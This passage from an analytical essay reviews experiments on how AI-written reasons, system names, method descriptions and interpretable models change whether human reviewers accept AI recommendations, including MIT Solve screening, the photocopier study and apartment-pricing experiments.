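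The 72 experts worked for MIT Solve or were among its reviewers and affiliates. The other participants were students or recent graduates, including 113 business undergraduates in Washington state who took part for course credit. On the subjective rejections, the coefficients imply that reasons raised acceptance by about 14 points among the experts and 11 among the rest, and the effects of AI did not differ significantly between the groups. The groups did differ on entries that GPT-4 recommended passing. With reasons on the screen, non-experts' pass rate for these entries was about 16 points higher than without AI, while experts' was only about 3 points higher.

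Expertise seems to protect people better in medicine. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that non-experts diagnosing skin cancer deferred to AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. The study compares kinds of user, not kinds of text. Clinicians plausibly did better because they know things about skin cancer that can prove a diagnosis wrong. Experience of health ventures doesn't establish where "good enough" begins, so an expert has less basis for disputing a well-written case for rejection.

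#### What the mouse clicks show

Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse clicks for everyone except MIT Solve's own staff, and treated many clicks as a sign that someone had examined an entry closely. They report that when the AI recommended failing an entry on objective criteria, closer examination led people to overrule it more often, especially when the recommendation came with written reasons. They interpret this as evidence of increased scrutiny.

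Their regression supports a weaker conclusion, that the AI appeared to have less influence on screeners who clicked a lot. Among screeners with no AI, those who clicked 2.7 times as much were about 39 percentage points less likely to pass these entries. Among screeners with written reasons, those who clicked 2.7 times as much were about 11 points less likely to pass them. The gap between the two groups was smaller among screeners who clicked more. But screeners with written reasons who clicked more did not overrule the AI more often than those who clicked less. If anything, they overruled it slightly less often.

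For the subjective rejections, people who saw only the recommendation were more likely to follow it if they clicked more. Among people who also saw reasons, this tendency was weaker and did not differ significantly from the pattern without AI. Lane and colleagues suggest that people without reasons had to search the application for whatever the AI had objected to, while those with reasons could just read them.

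That may be right, but nobody assigned screeners to click more or less. Screeners may have clicked more on an entry because they already doubted it. They also had to select the criterion an entry had failed on, which may have added a click to every rejection.

An on-screen clock counted down from two and a half minutes for each entry, and the written reasons ran to around 200 words, which would take most people over half a minute to read. Yet average decision times were about the same in all three conditions. If screeners read the reasons, they must have spent less time on something else, most likely the application. We can't tell from the average whether the reasons acted as a head start or as evidence, since that depends on how the verdicts differed between quick and slow decisions.

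### Reviewers who are unsure

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found a similar shift of attention but no significant increase in approval. Participants worked with AI advice about a shift plan, with and without explanations. They liked the explanations, and four said that explanations made them trust the advice more or be readier to act on it. But they did not accept significantly more advice with explanations than without, nor were they more confident in their decisions. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the explanation at the expense of the plan they were supposed to be deciding on.

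The study also measured confidence, which bears on borderline decisions. Less confident participants accepted more advice, whether or not it came with an explanation. If explanations mainly tipped people who were unsure, this relationship should have been steeper when explanations were present, but there was no reliable sign of that. The comparison pooled all the advice, so it could have missed a small effect on the closest decisions. The researchers suggest that their explanations were not prominent or concise enough to affect behaviour, but the point about prominence is hard to reconcile with the eye-tracking data.

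This result may differ from the one at MIT Solve because people often accept advice when they are unsure, which leaves little for the explanation to add. At MIT Solve, most people disagreed with the subjective rejections when they judged alone, so there was an opinion for the reasons to change. Both results fit the idea that people spend some of their checking time on the explanation, but only the MIT Solve result suggests that this changes what they approve.

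### When there is no agreed right answer

If reasons made screeners accept 12 points more of the subjective rejections, their decisions could have become better or worse. Lane and colleagues have changed their answer on this over the years, and accounts of their answer have changed even more.

In 2024, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* presented the written reasons as a strength, particularly effective for subjective criteria because they added credibility and context. But the experiment had found that people followed the AI more, which is an advantage only if the AI was right. The working paper was more cautious and had already reported that people given only recommendations chose better entries than either of the other groups.

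In the 2025 conference version, Lane and colleagues reported that people with AI did better than people without it in both conditions, and that adding reasons did not improve results further. They suggested that people followed the reasons because the text was persuasive and its verdicts on the different criteria were consistent with one another. This resembles the used-car experiment, where people accepted more advice when two extra verdicts from the same model agreed, although the agreement meant nothing.

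Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, an account of the 2026 version, reports that only the recommendations without reasons improved decisions. Reasons made people more likely to follow wrong recommendations to reject entries that an expert panel wanted to advance. According to Wright, the researchers now think that persuasive text replaced independent checking and discouraged people from overruling the AI when they should have. In 2024 they had drawn a more hopeful conclusion from the clicks. Wright also wrongly describes all 228 screeners as experienced, although 156 were students or recent graduates.

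#### Two ways of keeping score

The measure seems to have changed between versions. In the 2024 version, judges from MIT Solve each rated six randomly assigned entries, and the researchers compared the ratings of entries that screeners had passed and failed. Passed entries scored higher on innovativeness by 0.15 points when screeners had no AI, 0.37 when they had recommendations alone and 0.31 when they also had reasons. The gap was also slightly larger with recommendations alone for impact and fit with the challenge, but slightly larger with reasons for feasibility. The standard errors are about 0.05, so the differences between the two AI conditions are too small to rank them. By this measure, the 2025 version's modest conclusion looks right.

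The 2026 version used the verdicts of four experts to classify each decision as correct or incorrect, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an account by the software company Okoone. By that measure, reasons led people to advance fewer entries that the experts would have rejected, but to reject substantially more that the experts would have advanced.

A stricter standard alone would produce this pattern, so the pattern isn't evidence that the reasons impaired anyone's judgement. Whether the extra strictness was a mistake depends partly on what the organisation needs. MIT Solve wanted to remove more than half of the entries, but people working alone passed 68 per cent. Some screeners said in interviews that they give an entry the benefit of the doubt unless they see a clear reason to reject it. An organisation with too few reviewers might welcome a stricter standard,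 but one looking for unusual ideas would not.

The case against written reasons, at least in this experiment, also depends on a few experts' judgments of 17 health projects. In the 2024 figures, the two AI conditions differ mainly on these 17 subjective rejections. If GPT-4 had been wrong about all of them, the extra acceptance would have lowered the overall share of correct decisions by only about 4 percentage points. If it had been wrong about half, the effect would have been roughly zero.

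#### Panels, outcomes and consistency

A panel is least reliable on borderline cases. Suppose 60 per cent of qualified experts would pass an entry. If four randomly chosen experts vote independently, a majority will pass it just under half the time, they will tie just over a third of the time, and a majority will reject it the remaining 18 per cent of the time. The verdict therefore depends partly on who is on the panel. Random assignment ensures that all the groups face the same panel, so comparing them is still fair, but the comparison measures agreement with those four people.

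Average ratings avoid part of this problem because they don't require a line between right and wrong. Passing an entry slightly below average counts as a small mistake, and failing an outstanding one counts as a large mistake. This suits borderline decisions better than a simple count of errors. But the ratings still reflect the judges' tastes, and every judge may give poor marks to a project that is ahead of its time.

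Later outcomes only partly show whether a decision was right. They work tolerably well for loans, since borrowers repay or they don't, but the lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. They are a worse guide for new ventures. A rejected project may fail because it was rejected, and Lane and colleagues point out that the quality of a creative idea can be hard to measure even after someone has carried it out.

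It is easier to test whether a verdict depends on something it shouldn't than whether it is correct, because the test doesn't require knowing the right answer. An experimenter could give some reviewers a persuasive case for passing an entry and others an equally persuasive case for failing it. Both texts might contain true observations, so a sensible reviewer could reasonably move a little in either direction. But if most reviewers follow whichever text they get, the result depends more on the text than on the entry's merits, which is a bad way to run a competition.

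A text that tips one borderline decision does little harm if the arguments for and against the entry really are balanced, because either verdict is then about as good as the other. But the harm adds up when the text always pushes the same way. MIT Solve had more than 2,200 applicants for its 2024 challenges. If GPT-4 had rejected the same share of them on subjective criteria, and one screener had decided each application, adding written reasons to GPT-4's recommendations would have led screeners to reject roughly 90 more applicants.

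## Names, general descriptions and empty explanations of the method

The written reasons at MIT Solve were specific to each entry, so a screener who followed them may have been responding to a good argument. The software's name, or a general sentence about how it works, contains nothing specific to an entry, so if approval rises when the same words appear above every recommendation, it is much easier to show that the words swayed people. The exception is when the method suits some cases better than others, as with the lending model trained on almost no applicants under 21.

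### Different names for the same system

A lender can accurately call its scoring software an algorithm, a computer program or artificial intelligence. In two experiments, with 397 and 622 participants, the term used for automated decision-making systems changed how complex people thought the systems were and how much they trusted them. In a third experiment, with 954 people, describing fictitious AI products in ways that made them sound human made no overall difference to trust. These results concern people's opinions of the systems, not whether people approved the systems' decisions.

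To find out whether a name changes behaviour, researchers often ask people for an estimate, show them advice and let them revise. They then calculate the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone predicts that a share will cost $100 next month, and the advice is $140. The weight is 0 if she stays at $100, 0.25 if she moves to $110, and 1 if she moves to $140. The measure is undefined when the advice matches her first estimate and erratic when the two are close. A group average of 0.5 might mean that everyone moved halfway to the advice, or that half the people adopted it and half ignored it.

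Kausel, Chacón and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, used this measure to compare names. In their first study, 115 people said whose advice they would prefer for predicting stock prices and for measuring romantic attraction. They preferred an "algorithm" to a "chatbot" for both. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 568 people to one of several names and one of the tasks. In both tasks, participants were more likely to follow advice from an "algorithm" than from a "chatbot". The name therefore changed behaviour as well as stated preferences, but participants were not approving or rejecting decisions, and the researchers did not select borderline cases.

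A small difference in the weight given to the software's estimate can still change a borderline decision. Suppose a loan officer thinks an applicant has a 70 per cent chance of repaying, the software's estimate is 90, and the lender requires 78. If she gives the software a weight of 0.35, her final estimate is 77 per cent and she rejects the loan. With a weight of 0.45, it is 79 and she approves it. An officer who started at 50 per cent would reject the loan with either weight.

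Other comparisons of labels have had different results. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that lay people followed advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. But *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023) found no significant difference between advice labelled as coming from an "AI chatbot" and advice labelled as coming from a human "expert". The study had 118 students answer 2,828 multiple-choice questions in 25 subjects, with advice from an early GPT model. The weight they gave the advice also didn't differ significantly when it came with a written justification, or when it was right rather than wrong. If students gave right and wrong advice about the same weight, they can't have been very good at telling the two apart, so they should have been easy for a label to influence.

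These results may be compatible. If people rank an algorithm above a person and a chatbot below an algorithm, they could rate a chatbot and a human expert about equally. The tasks and participants differed too much to be sure, and an experiment with 118 students could miss a modest effect. The later study by Kausel and colleagues is better evidence on the effect of names alone, since comparing a chatbot with an expert also changes the supposed source of the advice.

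Some of this effect may be reasonable inference rather than sway. Someone who reads "chatbot" may reasonably suppose the advice comes from a general conversational program, and a purpose-built algorithm would forecast share prices better. An experimenter could test this by telling everyone how accurate the advice has been. If the difference between the names then disappears, people were using the name as a clue to accuracy. If the difference remains, it is much harder to defend.

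### General descriptions of how a system works

A description of a method gives more information than a name and can make an unfamiliar system seem less mysterious. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, tested whether such a description makes people more willing to use medical algorithms. In two experiments, participants rated how likely they would be to use a service that relied on either a doctor or an algorithm to identify skin cancer. Some first saw an explanation of how the doctor or the algorithm reaches a diagnosis. One version showed the algorithm comparing a photograph of a mole with a library of moles known to be benign or cancerous.

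On a seven-point scale, the explanation raised willingness to use the algorithm from 4.61 to 5.31 in one experiment and from 4.66 to 5.49 in the other. Willingness to use the doctor rose much less, from 5.18 to 5.32 and from 5.73 to 6.07. The explanation closed the gap between doctor and algorithm in the first experiment and roughly halved it in the second. But participants rated only their willingness to use a service and saw no diagnoses, borderline or clear. A patient willing to use the service may still reject its diagnosis of a particular mole.

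The researchers also ran two Google advertisements for a real skin cancer app. One said that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous, and the other said that it checks how similar they are to cancerous moles in shape, size and colour. The click rate was 3.3 per cent for the first and 6.4 per cent for the second. Clicks are real behaviour, but they may only show curiosity, and the second advertisement was also more concrete. The study's sample size of 14,013 counts appearances of the advertisements, not people. An advertising platform may also show the two texts to different kinds of people, so the comparison may not be properly randomised.

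#### When the result is a disappointment

An earlier experiment gave people a method description together with a result that mattered to them. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied 103 people on an online course whose essays other students had graded. A statistical procedure then adjusted the grades for harsh, generous or unreliable graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned each learner to one of three texts:

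- a sentence giving the grade and attributing it to the learner's peers
- the grade, with a description of the procedure and its purpose
- the same description, plus the original peer grades and how the procedure had adjusted them

Learners then rated their trust in the grading on a scale from 0 to 6. They had also graded their own essays, so Kizilcec could tell who had received a lower grade than expected.

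| | Trust if the grade was lower than expected | Trust if it was about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and method description | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Description and original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

The description had no significant effect on trust overall (p = 0.42), but its effect depended on whether learners were disappointed (p = 0.035). Kizilcec concludes that it restored trust among disappointed learners and that the others' trust did not vary. But the averages suggest that trust changed in both groups. With the description, trust was 0.70 points higher among disappointed learners and 0.48 points lower among the others, which removed the 1.16-point gap between them and slightly reversed it. By a rough calculation, neither change is statistically significant alone.

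The description gave learners a fairly good reason to think the grade fair, because it told them that the procedure had corrected for "bias and accuracy in grading". The version with the original grades gave them something to object to. A learner who sees that the procedure lowered her grade has learned something about her own case, and may reasonably trust the result less. Kizilcec suggests instead that the extra information may have confused people or drawn their attention back to the disappointing grade.

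Penn State's *To explain or not?* (2026) also found that explanations matter most when a result is unexpected. In the experiment, 227 single people used a fictitious dating site. The site told them it normally produced five "Top Picks", then gave them two, five or ten. Those who got five trusted the system without needing an explanation. A simple explanation increased trust among those who got ten, but those who got two needed a more detailed one.

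Greater detail helped disappointed people on the dating site but not on the course, perhaps because the kind of detail differed. The course added the original grades, which learners could use to dispute the result, while users of the dating site had no way to check whether two matches was the right number. Both studies measured trust, and neither let people reject the result and have it changed. Still, a reviewer who is surprised by a recommendation is in a similar position to these learners and users, and at MIT Solve too, written reasons had their clearest effect on rejections that most people would not have made themselves.

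### The photocopier experiment

A text with no information in it should provide a stricter test. Much of the research on empty explanations goes back to Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier at the City University of New York and asked to go first, in one of three ways:

- with no reason
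- "because I have to make copies", which is an empty reason, since nobody uses a photocopier for anything else
- "because I'm in a rush"

The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages to copy. The researchers counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 9 of 15 agreed | 14 of 15 | 15 of 16 |
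| Large favour | 6 of 25 agreed | 6 of 25 | 10 of 24 |

Langer and colleagues attribute the result in the top row to a habit of agreeing to a favour whenever a reason comes with it. When agreeing takes more effort, people pay attention to the reason itself, and an empty one no longer makes them more likely to agree.

The evidence from this famous experiment is weak. Of the 15 people given the empty reason, 14 agreed, compared with 9 of the 15 given no reason. An exact test of that five-person difference gives p = 0.08. The published result was significant because the researchers combined the empty and real reasons and compared both with no reason. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman points out that the difference between small and large favours is also uncertain. The empty reason raised agreement by 33 percentage points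 more for small favours than for large ones, with a standard error of 19. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypothesis, and people with more to copy may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Folkes tried to reproduce the result in the 1980s. Folkes's *Mindlessness or mindfulness* reports that people at photocopiers agreed less often when the reason was "I don't want to wait" than when it was "I feel really sick", so they were evidently paying attention to the reason. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, did not replicate the original findings, but they were only partial replications because Folkes changed some of the wording. Langer and colleagues replied, according to Gelman, that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not". This is consistent with their table, but it is a much weaker claim than the popular one that any reason will do.

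In a later experiment, summarised by the behavioural science company Irrational Labs, Heino and colleagues (2018) sent teenagers text messages reminding them to wear a motion sensor. Some messages began "Because your participation is precious", and others gave no reason. Again, the reason made no reliable difference to how long the teenagers wore the sensor.

Even if the original result is sound, its implications for borderline decisions are unclear. A loan officer with sixty files may treat each approval as a small favour and barely read the text, in which case an empty reason could sway her. But a borderline file is the kind most likely to make her stop and think, and on Langer and colleagues' account an empty reason should then have no effect. If empty reasons instead shifted her approval threshold for all files, they would mainly affect decisions on the borderline ones.

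### Empty explanations of software

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues adapted the photocopier experiment to software. They asked 30 people with a background in information technology to plan meals for an imaginary mother, using a mock-up of a nutrition app. The mother wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, but would eat it if avoiding it affected her weight loss too much. For lunch, the app recommended salad and offered two alternatives. The brief gave participants a reason to accept the salad and a reason to reject it, making this one of the few experiments to use a deliberately borderline decision.

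None of the ten participants who saw no explanation chose the salad, compared with four of the ten who saw an empty explanation and four of the ten who saw a real one. The median response to "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" was 3 out of 5 with no explanation, 4 with an empty one and 5 with a real one.

With groups this small, the difference between none and four could be chance (p = 0.09 by an exact test). A more serious problem is that the "empty" explanation was not empty. It told participants that "you will reach the best result with the recommendation" because the algorithm had calculated it. The reference to the calculation is uninformative, but the promise of the best result is a claim about how well the salad would work, which is what the mother's willingness to eat it depended on. The four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for her.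 They may have been too trusting, but they were responding to what the explanation said and not merely to its presence.

#### Accuracy and random highlights

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, used explanations that were closer to empty. They recruited 327 people, of whom 286 gave usable answers, to judge whether 15 tweets were offensive. Participants judged the tweets first alone, then again with a system's verdicts on the screen. The researchers varied how often the system was right (97, 76 or 3 per cent of the time) and whether it highlighted the words that had most influenced its verdict, random words or nothing. The highlights were meant to explain individual verdicts rather than describe the system's method. The tweets were not borderline, because the researchers used only those on which all the human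 annotators had agreed.

The last column of the table shows how often people switched to the system's verdict when they had judged a tweet correctly and the system had judged it wrongly.

| System's accuracy | Highlighted words | Average trust rating | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Influential | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 76% | Influential | 2.6 | 12% |
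| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 3% | Influential | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 7% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |

Accuracy mattered most for trust. Every version of the 97 per cent system scored higher than every version of the 76 per cent system, which scored higher than every version of the least accurate one. Explanations never raised reported trust, and random highlights significantly lowered it for the 76 per cent system.

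Behaviour did not always match the ratings. People gave the most accurate system its highest trust rating when it highlighted nothing, yet they were much more likely to accept its mistakes when it highlighted the influential words. The difference is large but rests on few answers. A system that is right 97 per cent of the time makes at most about one mistake in 15 tweets, so with around 32 people in each group, 36 per cent represents roughly a dozen people changing one answer each. Papenmeier and colleagues call the behavioural results ambiguous.

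Random highlights didn't make people more willing to accept the system's corrections either. When participants had first judged a tweet wrongly and the system was right, those who saw random highlights switched less often than those who saw none, at all three levels of accuracy (19 per cent versus 26, 19 versus 33, and 25 versus 33).

In the experiment on fake hotel reviews, by contrast, random highlights probably did lead people to follow the model more. One difference is that people can usually recognise an offensive tweet but can hardly tell a fake review from a real one. People who know why a tweet is offensive will notice when the system highlights "the" and "Tuesday", but they may assume that the highlighted words in a review matter if they don't know what gives a fake away. An online experiment with 162 people fits this explanation. On a task where correct answers were hard to recognise,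 people who saw potentially misleading explanations trusted an unreliable system more than those who saw only its predictions.

A study of songs from the Eurovision Song Contest fits it less well. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people whether a song had been a winner or a loser, and gave some of them plausible explanations that did not reflect how the AI had reached its prediction. Fewer people followed the AI when given these bogus explanations than when given none. Guessing how a song did is hard, but people have strong views about songs, and participants tended to stick with their own intuitions. Perhaps having an opinion of their own, good or bad, protects people from empty explanations. If so, reviewers who are torn over a borderline decision would be the most vulnerable to them.

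More recent experiments with language models don't settle this. The used-car study, for instance, compared real explanations with none but didn't test empty ones. Eiband and colleagues recommended in 2019 that researchers include empty explanations as a baseline, because otherwise they can't tell whether people are responding to an explanation's content or only to its presence.

### Why a description might raise approval

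One proposed mechanism is an *illusion of understanding*, the belief that one understands something better than one does. Cadario and colleagues demonstrated it by asking people to rate their understanding of how a doctor or an algorithm examines skin scans, before and after they wrote out the steps. Trying to describe the steps exposed gaps in their knowledge, and their ratings fell more for the doctor than for the algorithm. People had preferred doctors because they felt they understood them, though that feeling was partly unjustified. A short method description could give people the same feeling about an algorithm, and they might then approve more of its decisions without having learned when it goes wrong.

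The experiments on skin cancer support part of this account, since explaining the algorithm raised both felt understanding and willingness to use it. But felt understanding does not seem to fully explain the rise in willingness. In the experiment where explanations had the larger effect on ratings of the doctor, felt understanding of the doctor rose by 0.95 points and willingness by only 0.34. For the algorithm, the rises were 1.42 and 0.83. Willingness therefore rose more per point of understanding for the algorithm than for the doctor, and the other experiment shows the same pattern. The doctor's ratings may have had less room to rise. Or people may have learned from the description that the algorithm does roughly what they would hope.

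A second possibility is that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence. Writing one takes work, and developers who do that work may also have tested their system properly. This would explain why nonsensical highlights can lower trust, since such highlights suggest that the developers were careless. It would also explain why accuracy mattered more than explanations to the people judging tweets, who could see the system's mistakes and so had little need for indirect signs of quality.

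The third explanation is that people draw reasonable conclusions from the wording. Descriptions that seem neutral to an experimenter often contain a claim that the system is good. The learners read that the procedure corrected for bias, the prospective patients read that the algorithm used moles known to be cancerous, and the meal planners read that the salad would give the best result. Readers who become more favourable are not making a mistake if those claims are true, but if the claims are false or exaggerated, they have been misled about the facts, which is a different problem from being swayed by the form of an explanation.

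An experiment on borderline loans could separate the three causes. Every officer would see the same files, scores and recommendations, along with the true repayment rate for applicants with similar scores. Some would also read an accurate description of the model, some an equally long text with no content, and some nothing more. If explanations work as a sign of competence, neither text should make much difference, because the officers already know how well the system performs. If officers draw conclusions from the wording, only the accurate description should affect approval. If the cause is an illusion of understanding, even the empty text might raise approval, as long as it makes officers feel they know how the model works. Asking half of the officers to write out the model's steps before they decide should then remove the effect in that half.

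## Showing reviewers the model's actual working

Someone who reads that an algorithm compares moles with a library of known ones still can't work out what it will conclude about a particular mole. With an *interpretable model*, she can. A person can read such a model's rule and use it to calculate the output for any case. A lender might use this one:

score = 70 + 5 × (years in present job, up to six) − (debt payments as a percentage of income)

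Suppose the lender still recommends approval at 60 or above. An applicant who has spent two years in her job and pays 19 per cent of her income towards debts scores 70 + 10 − 19 = 61. The officer can see that two more percentage points of debt would have led to a refusal, and that last spring's late payment did not affect the score. She could not have learned either fact from the description "a statistical model trained on past loans". But she still can't tell from the rule how many people with a score of 61 repay, or whether five points is a sensible amount to add for each year in a job.

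*Rules or Weights?* (2026) studies two common forms of readable model: weights, as in this formula, and decision trees, which are branching sets of simple rules. Researchers often test people's understanding of a model by asking them to predict its output for new cases, but people can pass this test without knowing the rule. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 23 of the participants who saw fully correct explanations correctly predicted at least 80 per cent of an AI's decisions. Of these 23, only 12 could state the AI's rule, while nine stated a wrong one and two reported no pattern.

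A lender could instead keep an opaque model and add software that estimates which factors mattered. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues against this for high-stakes decisions and recommends interpretable models. These can be slightly less accurate. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an opaque model correctly ranked 91.7 per cent of pairs of cases with different outcomes, and an interpretable one ranked 90.0 per cent correctly.

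The same study found a risk in adding software to explain a model's predictions. LIME, a popular tool, explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to similar cases. In one mode it stores the results twice, with opposite signs, and the researchers found that reading the more obvious copy reversed every explanation. A loan officer might then see low debt listed as a point against the loan. This can't happen when her screen shows the rule that produced the score.

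### The fashion company

DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, found that staff at Tapestry, the company that owns Coach and Kate Spade, followed a model less readily when they could read it. The staff were allocators, who decide how many of each product to send to each store. For half of the decisions, they received recommendations from a readable model, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of data, including promotions and holidays, and was much harder to understand. When allocators felt very uncertain, they accepted more of the machine-learning model's recommendations and got better results with it.

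DeStefano and colleagues then interviewed 14 employees and concluded that the readable model had encouraged "overconfident troubleshooting". Allocators who thought they understood the model felt able to overrule it. Brown reports in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, published by the MIT Sloan School of Management, that they often made up stories about how the sales figures had led to a surprising recommendation, and rejected it on that basis. When the two models performed about equally well, overruling the readable one led to more frequent stockouts and lower sales and revenue. An illusion of understanding may make people more willing to use an algorithm, as in the skin cancer experiments, but at Tapestry a similar feeling seems to have made allocators more willing to reject its advice.

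The experiment can't show that readability itself lowered approval, because the two models used different data and could recommend different quantities. The allocators also knew that colleagues had helped to develop and test the machine-learning model. DeStefano and colleagues think that allocators accepted that model more because they knew this and because it was hard to question. Some of the overruling of the readable model was probably justified. An allocator who knows that a model uses only three weeks of sales has a good reason to ignore it just before a holiday. But the poor results suggest that allocators also overruled it many times without good reason.

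*Keep It Mystic?* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment that avoids most of these problems. Participants made forecasts with advice from a simple algorithm that was the best possible one for the task. The researchers explained its principles to only one group. That group understood the algorithm better, but valued its advice less, used it less and made worse forecasts. *The risk of algorithm transparency* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2022) reports later experiments in which people received identical advice from algorithms of varying complexity. They used the advice much less if they considered the algorithm too simple.

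Distrusting the simple method was a mistake in the 2020 experiment, because no more complex method could have done better. Such distrust is often sensible, though, since a simple method may leave out something important. Forecasters adjust a number rather than approve or reject a decision, and neither set of experiments singled out borderline cases. But a loan officer who sees that her lender's score depends on only two facts might distrust it too.

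### The same prices with the rule shown or hidden

The most thorough experiments on readable models come from Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In four experiments, they asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with help from a simple statistical model. In the first, everyone given a model saw the same apartments, the same eight facts about each and, with one exception, the same predicted prices. The researchers randomised whether the model used two of the facts (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and whether participants could see how much each fact added to the price. Participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own price.

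People who saw the two-fact rule predicted the model best. Their guesses were off by an average of $132,000, compared with $206,000 to $261,000 in the other groups. Those who saw all eight weights did worst. But people who could predict the model didn't follow it more closely. On ten ordinary apartments, their own prices differed from the model's by an average of $155,000 if they saw the two-fact rule and $151,000 if they had the eight-fact model with its rule hidden. They would have been more accurate if they had copied the model.

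The last two apartments were unusual, and tested whether people would catch a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see this rule stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't (p = 0.003), although the researchers had expected that seeing it would help people notice the mistake. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it has no true price. The other apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, was real, and people who saw the rule priced it less accurately than people who didn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, had much the same results.

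In the third experiment, however, 1,000 participants priced all the apartments themselves before they saw a model, and the visible rule made no significant difference to how well they caught the mistakes, perhaps because they had already noticed the unusual number of bathrooms. In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave 800 people the two-fact model and randomised whether its rule was visible and whether a message flagged the unusual apartments as possible outliers. The table shows the average prices that participants gave for two apartments that the model had overpriced, so lower figures are better.

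| | Rule shown | Rule hidden | Rule shown, with warning | Rule hidden, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three bathrooms, 726 square feet | $1.43m | $1.32m | $1.27m | $1.27m |
| Three bathrooms, 350 square feet | $1.03m | $0.92m | $0.89m | $0.84m |

Without the warning, people who saw the rule gave prices about $110,000 higher than people who didn't. When the warning was given, both groups corrected the model more, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

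Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the visible rule overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the bathrooms. That fits the effect of the warning, but a crowded screen should have done more harm with eight weights than with two, and the number of facts had no strong effect on whether people caught the mistakes. Alternatively, people who could see three bathrooms adding $1,050,000 may have checked the sum, found it correct and not asked whether a third bathroom in a tiny apartment is worth that much.

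Detail about the method made people use good advice less in the forecasting experiment and resist bad advice less in three of the four apartment experiments. An organisation that looked only at its approval rate might mistake the first effect for healthy scepticism and the second for justified trust.

### Surprising and unsurprising outputs

Seeing a system's working may raise or lower people's opinion of it, depending on what they thought of its output. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, asked 41 online workers to write about an emotional experience while a meter rated how positive the writing was. Everyone saw the overall rating. A randomly chosen group also saw each word coloured by how positive or negative the model rated it. The model added up the words' weights, so the colours showed nearly all of its working. Afterwards, participants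 rated the meter's accuracy and said how positive they thought their own writing was.

Without the colours, people judged the meter almost entirely by how closely it agreed with them. The correlation between the size of the disagreement and perceived accuracy was −0.90. With the colours it was −0.18, which was not statistically significant. Springer and Whittaker's regression implies that someone who agreed exactly with the meter would rate its accuracy at 7.0 without the colours and 5.6 with them. Someone who disagreed by two points would rate it 3.5 without them and 4.2 with them.

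The fall among people who agreed with the meter was probably reasonable. One participant noticed that the model had treated "thrilled" as very positive in "I was not thrilled". A model that ignores "not" will fail on other texts even if it rates this one correctly, and this model explained only a quarter of the variation in people's moods when its makers tested it. The rise among people who disagreed with the meter is harder to defend. They did learn that it was responding to their words, which not everyone realised without the colours (one person thought it measured typing speed). But the participant who spotted the mistake about "thrilled" still thought that the meter "did a good job on the whole".

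The pattern resembles the one in the experiment on peer-graded essays, where the method description seemed to reassure only the disappointed learners. Both studies measured opinions, and the evidence from the meter study is thin because it had only 41 participants. Still, it suggests that an average effect near zero can be misleading, since the same display may reassure one reviewer and put off another.

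### What the model leaves out and where it fails

In psychologists' standard example of when to overrule a good formula, the formula predicts very well who will go to the cinema each week, but anyone who knows that a person has just broken a leg should ignore its prediction for that person. To use such knowledge properly, a reviewer needs to know whether the model already accounts for it. An officer who hears that an applicant's employer is about to close should lower her estimate if the model uses no information about employers, but if it already accounts for the closure, she would be counting it twice.

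Listing a model's inputs can be enough to reduce people's errors, even if the rule itself stays hidden. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, asked people to predict demand for 20 products with help from an algorithm. People tended to blend their own prediction with the algorithm's, when they should have departed from it only to allow for facts it lacked. This raised their errors by 20 to 61 per cent. In a second experiment, showing people which inputs the algorithm used reduced their errors by 25 per cent. In a third, steering people to adjust the algorithm's prediction only for facts it lacked, instead of blending, reduced errors by 34 per cent.

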